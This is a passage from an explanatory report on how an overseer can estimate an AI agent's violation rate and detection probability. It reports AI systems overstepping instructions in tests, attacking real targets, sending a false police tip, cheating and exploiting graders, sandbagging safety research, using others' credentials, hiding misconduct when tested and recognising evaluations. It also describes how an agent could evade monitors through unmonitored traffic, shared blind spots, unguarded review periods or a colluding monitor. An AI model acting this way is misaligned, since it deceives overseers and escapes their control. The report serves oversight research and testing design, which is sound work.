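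which means whenever the detection probability d is below 40%. The threshold for deterrence has doubled from 20%, and the company's 50 ranked reviews, which give exactly 40%, no longer leave any margin. Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, though. In AISI's tests, some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

Wijk and colleagues could not estimate how often such attacks happen. The seven questions the investigators had agreed on with OpenAI covered a period that ended on 13 July and did not include whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. The investigators also note that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of its own incidents, which were separate from AISI's. With that access, METR could look for similar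 unnoticed cases and count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Why better monitoring can raise the count

The public knows only about violations that somebody detected and then disclosed. The expected number of known incidents is therefore

actions × violation rate × detection probability × share disclosed.

Suppose better training cuts the agent's violations from 100 a month to 60, while a better monitor raises the detection probability from 20% to 50%. The company now catches 30 violations a month instead of 20, even though undetected violations have fallen from 80 to 30. Anyone who saw only the catches would think the agent had become 50% worse. The company faces the same ambiguity as in the earlier example, where 20 catches were consistent with either 5 or 80 undetected violations. Outsiders also have to guess what share of its catches the company discloses.

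Some studies try to check whether publicity explains a rise in reported incidents. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* (2026) describes one that reviewed more than 180,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and identified 698 incidents related to scheming. The number of credible incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period, while online discussion of scheming grew only 1.7-fold. If reports rise in proportion to discussion, a 2.9-fold increase remains after accounting for publicity. But if people also used agents 2.9 times as much by the end of the period, the rate of incidents per task didn't change.

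Developers' own disclosures are probably incomplete too. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports roughly 30 disclosures by four developers between July and October 2026, but the executive's own tally is over 80. The difference may partly reflect what he counts as one incident, as with AISI's count of 1, 10 or 19.

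He also lists some long delays. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. Such delays make recent months look better than they were. If every incident took 72 days to surface, a list compiled on 31 October would contain nothing that happened after 20 August. A company that had doubled its audits on 1 September would see no incidents listed for September or October and might conclude that the agent had responded to the audits.

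Overseers can reduce the bias by searching old records. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations since the July incident. Any further cases AISI finds will make its record look worse than that of an organisation that never searched, so ranking organisations by their number of known incidents would be a mistake.

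### Activity that nobody monitors

Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately. Anthropic could test this claim by running its monitor on AISI's transcripts, mixed with ordinary ones. But a monitor can flag only the activity that reaches it, and the share of a model's activity that does is called coverage.

CNA reported in October 2026 that outside researchers estimated OpenAI's system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents whose models were at least as strong as GPT-5.5. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

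Suppose an overseer with coverage in that range detects 95% of the violations in the traffic it sees. Its overall detection probability is then

0.75 × 0.95 = 71% at the low end and 0.94 × 0.95 = 89% at the high end.

A monitor that misses 5% of the violations in the traffic it covers will miss between 11% and 29% of all violations if it covers between 75% and 94% of traffic. At 75% coverage, a perfect monitor would raise the share of all violations caught only from 71% to 75%, while extending the existing monitor to 94% of traffic would raise it to 89%. An overseer in this position should usually spend its money on coverage first.

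These figures assume that violations are spread evenly over the traffic. An agent that knew which part went unmonitored could commit all its violations there, where the detection probability is zero. An overseer who relied on the 71% average would wrongly expect to deter it. The incident record would contain none of these violations, so it would look excellent.

Coverage also affects the violation rate a company infers from the violations it catches. If it catches 19 violations and divides by 95%, it concludes that the agent committed 20. If it allows for coverage, its estimate is between 21 and 27.

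### The US definition of a control incident

Organisations can't combine their counts unless they use the same definition. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. The guidance calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order requires that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

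National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies, controls or measures can be explicit or implicit, but their purpose must be to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one.

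Existing definitions didn't fit such cases well. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, somebody attacks a system, whereas here the AI system causes the trouble. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. In slides from May, NIST proposed a category of "AI-induced incidents", which required actual harm. The October definition doesn't require harm, so it can include AISI's July case, in which AISI found no harm.

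The word "uninstructed" excludes actions directed by the operator or by an adversary. This keeps red-team attempts out of the count, as an overseer needs to do to estimate propensity. It also excludes prompt injection, where an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document it reads. A company that wants to predict its total losses has to count these cases separately, since its customers would suffer the same harm.

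Some cases are hard to classify. In Anthropic's own incidents, the company had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to real systems. The models were doing roughly what they had been asked to do, but to targets that nobody had intended. People could also reasonably disagree about which actions are "significant". Two companies with identical agents might therefore report different numbers.

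The definition also doesn't distinguish calculated violations from misunderstandings, since an agent that oversteps because it believes it has permission still takes an uninstructed action. A count of control incidents can therefore be used to estimate the violation rate, but not what share of violations a higher chance of detection would deter.

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance asks organisations to share details of incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, to inform the public as early as feasible. Because sharing is voluntary, the reports will come disproportionately from organisations willing to share. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would require the Pentagon's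 largest AI suppliers to report some security incidents within 72 hours, but The Vanguard USA noted in October that it had only gone to committee.

### What a report needs to contain

An incident report written for security staff explains what went wrong and how to prevent it. Updating a game-theoretic model also requires facts about the period when nothing went wrong, which AISI's report is unusually good at providing.

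| What the report should give | What it helps to estimate | What AISI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The violation rate | 122 runs, with the number for each of the two models involved |
| Policy in force | How the violation rate depends on oversight | Filters off, internet access on, no monitor watching the runs live |
| Time to detection | How much harm happens first, and how many recent cases are still unknown | Activity from 25 July, an alert on 28 July |
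| Who noticed | Which safeguard worked | General security monitoring, and separately the project's maintainer |

Exposure should include every run or change under the same conditions, including the ordinary ones. The exposure data should also record whether the agents could communicate and whether they could have completed their tasks honestly, because both mattered so much in July.

The policy in force means what the overseer actually did, which may differ from its written plan, and what the agent knew about it. Suppose the company reports five catches in 10,000 changes at a detection probability of 40%. That would be strong evidence against modeling the agent with λ = 5, which predicts 27 catches. But if the reviewers were on holiday and nobody told the agent, the low count might only reflect unread flags.

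Time to detection shows how much of the harm the overseer could still prevent. AISI isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but some of the activity had begun up to three days earlier. A model fitted to such a case should credit the overseer only with the harm it prevented.

If the company knows who noticed each violation, it can estimate its monitor's detection probability from real violations. Suppose customers and outside researchers report ten violations in a year, and the monitor had already flagged six of them. The monitor's detection probability is then about 60%, if outsiders are equally likely to notice the violations it flags and those it misses. With only ten cases, the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 83%. The estimate is also too high if some violations are hidden so well that neither the monitor nor outsiders notice them.

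## Assumptions that remain untested

Red-team contests and incident reports can correct many of the numbers in the software company's audit game, but the corrected numbers apply to the company's agent only if several assumptions hold. Results under a single audit policy can't determine the agent's payoffs. Apart from those payoffs, the game depends on five assumptions that researchers have so far tested only indirectly.

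### A model behaves under test as it does in use

When the company uses a violation rate measured in a test as the rate in ordinary work, it assumes that the agent behaves the same way in both. This assumption could be false if the agent has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is in a test. If the agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate is too low and the company overestimates its own safety, whereas worse behaviour in tests leads the company to underestimate it.

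Models often recognise tests, and newer ones seem to do so more. During one OpenAI training run in 2025, measured evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a later OpenAI study of six models, whose written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases. They mistook comparable cases from real programming work for tests 4.6% to 23.5% of the time.

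Developers also look for test awareness that doesn't appear in a model's written output. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from tools that read a model's internal states. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. The software company would need both to correct its violation rate.

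Some evidence suggests that models behave better in tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which a model's covert behaviour increased after researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), training cut the o3 model's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warns that better recognition of tests may have affected the result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told models that a task that tempted them to cheat was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. But if a company measured a rate of 7% in a test and the rate in use was 34%, it would expect only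 about a fifth of the actual violations.

In OpenAI's study, by contrast, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in 22.8% when they thought the test measured resistance to malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

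Believing that a situation is a test can also make bad behaviour easier to justify. When Mythos 5 misjudged its targets in AISI's follow-up to the July incident, it always mistook real targets for simulated ones, according to The Indian Express. Some models may react little to that belief. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour.

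With evidence this mixed, the company can't apply a standard correction to its test results, but it may still be able to use the tests to compare models. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. In another post, OpenAI reports that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use.

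### What a clean test record means if the agent is strategic

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that testers have to allow for a model that adapts to the test. This matters even if the model has no desires or real understanding. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode, which made the tests misleading.

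In a hypothetical example, a developer runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times if it never misbehaves during those tests. The developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write vulnerable code once in use. Suppose a misaligned assistant gains only from violations in use.

| How the misaligned assistant behaves | Chance of passing every test | Violations in 10,000 uses if it passes |
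|---|---|---|
| It violates 1% of the time everywhere | 0.004% | 100 |
| It can't tell tests from use, and picks its best rate | 37% | 10 |
| It violates only when something shows that the case is real, which happens in 1% of uses | 100% | 100 |
| It always recognises tests | 100% | 10,000 |

After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the assistant is misaligned is less than 1 in 20,000 if the first row describes misaligned assistants, but 27% if the second row does. It stays at 50% if either of the last two does.

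More tests don't necessarily help. An assistant that can't tell tests from use would respond to 10,000 tests by lowering its violation rate from about 0.1% to 0.01%. It would still pass 37% of the time, although it would then commit only about one violation in use. If the assistant waits for a sign that a case is real before committing a violation, extra tests achieve nothing. With 1,000 tests, waiting for such signs is its best strategy if they appear in more than about 0.1% of real uses and never in tests.

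Kovařík and colleagues warn against mistaking results about these simple models for results about real systems. An assistant might, for example, do harm that the testers don't recognise as harm. One reply is that developers will always be able to make tests look real, or will detect scheming by examining a model's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues regard both claims as bets on how future methods will perform against future models. Others, by contrast, think that testing will eventually fail against very capable systems, and that work on better tests therefore creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this view far from conclusive.

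The most direct experiment would change what the agent believes while keeping the task the same. The company could plant harmless opportunities for a violation in ordinary work and offer the same opportunities in an obvious test. If the true violation rates were 34% and 7%, about 50 runs of each would usually reveal the difference. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% would take about 47,000 runs of each, so this works only for opportunities tempting enough to produce many violations. The planted opportunities also have to look real. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check this, because it measures how easily models recognise a given evaluation as well as how good each model is at recognising evaluations.

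### The red team is at least as able as the agent

When the company treats a red team's attack success rate as an upper limit on the agent's, it assumes that the red team is at least as able as the agent. If the agent is more able, the limit is too low and the company overestimates its safety. When a model plays the red team, a shortfall is usually due to under-elicitation, meaning the testers fail to draw out the best the model can do. They may give it poor tools, unhelpful instructions or too little time, or the model may hold back.

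One of OpenAI's models has held back on safety research, a related kind of work. thezvi quotes an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-6 Astra met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria on coding tasks described as capabilities research, but only about 10% on matched tasks described as safety research. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the difference was strategic, and suggested that Astra may find such tasks questionable but not want to refuse openly.

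A company that asks such a model to attack its monitor could easily get the same reduced effort. If the shortfall were the same, a measured attack success rate of 45% would correspond to 72% at full effort. If the company catches every failed attempt, that is still below the 80% at which deterrence fails in the example. However, the worst-case loss would be 60% higher than predicted. Nobody has shown that the ratio for research tasks applies to attacks.

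Good behaviour can cause under-elicitation. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that a model might underperform in a test because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because it wants to be deployed or to face less monitoring. A model that is reluctant to deceive is a poor stand-in for one that isn't. Better training could therefore lower the red team's success rate without strengthening the defences.

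The gap may widen as models improve. Human red-teamers get better slowly, while the agent may gain a lot of skill with each release. Once the agent programs much better than the red-teamers, they also can't judge whether an attack it wrote was its best. A model that recognises tests more often has more opportunities to hold back. Jordan Taylor of AISI, writing in a personal capacity, considers today's oversight fairly decent but expects growing capabilities to be the main problem, including situational awareness and skill at tasks people find hard to understand.

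Better models can also make better red teams, so the gap won't necessarily widen. OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. The auditors change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. If the auditors improve as fast as the agents they test, the gap could stay the same or shrink.

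The company could test its elicitation by hiding an ability it has already measured. It would take a model that succeeds in 60% of attacks, train a copy to succeed in only 20%, and give the copy to testers who don't know either figure. If they got it back to 55%, their methods would deserve some confidence. Success would be only partial evidence, because a shortfall that researchers create on purpose may be easier to undo than one that arises by itself. UK AISI published a related contest in December 2025, which compared ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

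### The monitor deserves trust, and its errors are independent

The audit game assumes that the monitor's error rates are fixed. Many calculations also assume that safeguards fail independently, as the company does whenever it multiplies their miss rates.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of violations, and the company catches a violation if either check finds it. If their errors are independent, both checks miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of violations. If they miss exactly the same violations, both miss 10%. In between, if m is each check's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

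m² + ρm(1 − m).

| Correlation (ρ) | Share of violations that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the share of violations that both checks miss, compared with independent checks, and models trained on much of the same code could easily have a higher correlation. If neither check can recognise one kind of flaw that makes up 5% of violations, and their other misses are independent, together they miss about 5.3%. That figure applies to the mix of violations in the test, but an agent that knew about the shared blind spot could use it every time, and both checks would then miss every violation. The agent might do this unintentionally if it learned the flaw from the same code as the checks.

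Shared errors can also make the safety estimate too low. In the company's ordinary process, it catches a violation only if the monitor sends it to a reviewer and the reviewer recognises it. The company multiplies 50% by 80% and expects to catch 40%. If the violations that the monitor ranks highest are also the easiest for people to recognise, the company could catch up to 50%. If they are the hardest, it could catch as few as 30%. The company can avoid this problem by measuring its reviewers' accuracy on violations that the monitor has flagged.

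Checks are especially likely to fail together when they use the same evidence. In AISI's cheating tests, asking a model whether it had cheated and reading its written reasoning were both unreliable, and both depend on the model's own words. Suppose asking missed 50% of cases and reading missed 40%. Together they would miss 20% if their failures were independent, but could miss as many as 40% if their failures overlapped. Help Net Security reports that AISI currently combines an AI monitor with manual review. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

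The company can measure the overlap by sending the same planted violations through every check and counting how many escape them all. With 500 violations, it should expect about 5 joint misses if the correlation is 0 and about 14 if it is 0.2. If it chose 0.2 whenever it saw nine or more joint misses, it would be wrong about 7% of the time when the correlation was 0 and about 6% of the time when it was 0.2. The company should instruct the agent to write some of the violations, because it needs to know whether the monitor misses what this particular agent produces. Repeating the test with another developer's monitor would show whether a different origin reduces the overlap.

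It is harder to test whether the monitor can be trusted. A monitor that favoured the agent could do well in the contest by flagging every violation a red team wrote, and still let the agent's own violations through. The company's detection probability would then be close to zero instead of 40%. The main argument for trusting the monitor is that a weaker model is less able to do this. That argument assumes the monitor's ability has been measured correctly, so under-elicitation could undermine it too.

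The company could test for favouritism directly by giving the monitor the same violations twice, once with the agent named as the author and once with a human engineer named. If the monitor gave lower scores to the code attributed to the agent, the company would have good reason to replace the monitor. Equal scores would rule out only favouritism that depends on the label, since a monitor might recognise the agent's style without one.

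### Parameters stay the same between releases

The company calibrates the game on one version of its agent and uses the results for the next, which assumes that the results carry over. OpenAI warns that evidence that gave confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, partly because a newer model may detect a test that an older one treated as real.

Related models often differ greatly. In Anthropic's replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked far more often than three other models. Astra made a weaker effort on safety research, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, although the two did similarly on most alignment tests. On detection, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that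 many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

An outdated violation rate can be too high or too low, since training may make the next agent behave better or worse, but an outdated detection probability is more likely to make the safety estimate too high. Suppose the company's detection probability starts at 40% and falls by a tenth of its value with each release. At the seventh release, it drops below the 20% that deterrence requires. A test with 100 planted violations has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the company would probably miss the change between consecutive releases. If it always compared the latest result with the original, it would probably notice the decline after about five releases.

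Some apparent changes in behaviour may come from evaluation awareness. On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%. Yet Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice tentatively thinks Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, but is better at recognising traps. A company that looked only at the benchmark would conclude that its agent had improved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes evaluation awareness as the "blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

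The company could run the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks to separate changes in the agent from changes in its work. OpenAI's simulated deployments allow this comparison. When a task involves software tools, another model simulates the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation. The company could also forecast the detection probability and violation rate for each release before testing it. After several releases, it would know how far off its forecasts usually are and could widen its safety margin accordingly.

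### The overseer keeps to its announced policy

In the audit game, the company can deter every violation by committing to audits in advance, but only if it carries out the announced audits even when they are expensive and rarely find anything.

The company's engineers have good reasons to skip reviews. Of the 50 flagged changes they read each month, five are violations. They recognise four of these and find nothing in the other 46 changes. An engineer who approved every flagged change without reading it would be right 90% of the time.

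According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the pace of AI development and soaring computing costs are straining the researchers who evaluate the most advanced models. Those researchers test models before release, but a company that audits an agent in daily use faces the same rising costs.

Public promises are hard to enforce when their terms are loose. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's plan for independent evaluators with employee-level access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, who get some of the resources its researchers have, depending on what each evaluation needs. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary accord it signed at the White House. It is harder to dispute whether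 a promise to carry out 50 reviews a month has been kept, because anyone with access to the records can count them.

Lapses in review usually make the safety estimate too high, and the size of the error depends on when they happen. Suppose the company skips a quarter of its reviews over a year. If it skips them evenly and at random, its detection probability is 30% every month, and a perfectly rational agent still refrains from violations. If it does every review for nine months and none for the other three, the average is also 30%, but an agent that knows which months are unguarded commits 30,000 violations. Agents that share information would discover the gap sooner. An agent that never learns of the gap may keep complying, but the company will catch none of its accidental violations during those three months.

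Most red-team contests can't test the assumption that the blue team will carry out the reviews it promised, because the blue team has no other work to do. A more realistic contest would last for months, most of them without attacks, and let the blue team spend its review time on other paid work. The referee would record how many of the promised reviews took place and plant a few violations to check whether the reviewers were paying attention. Half of the teams could use a release system that holds randomly chosen changes until someone signs off on them. If those teams did more reviews but caught no more of the planted violations than the other teams, the system would have led people to sign off on more changes without reading them carefully.
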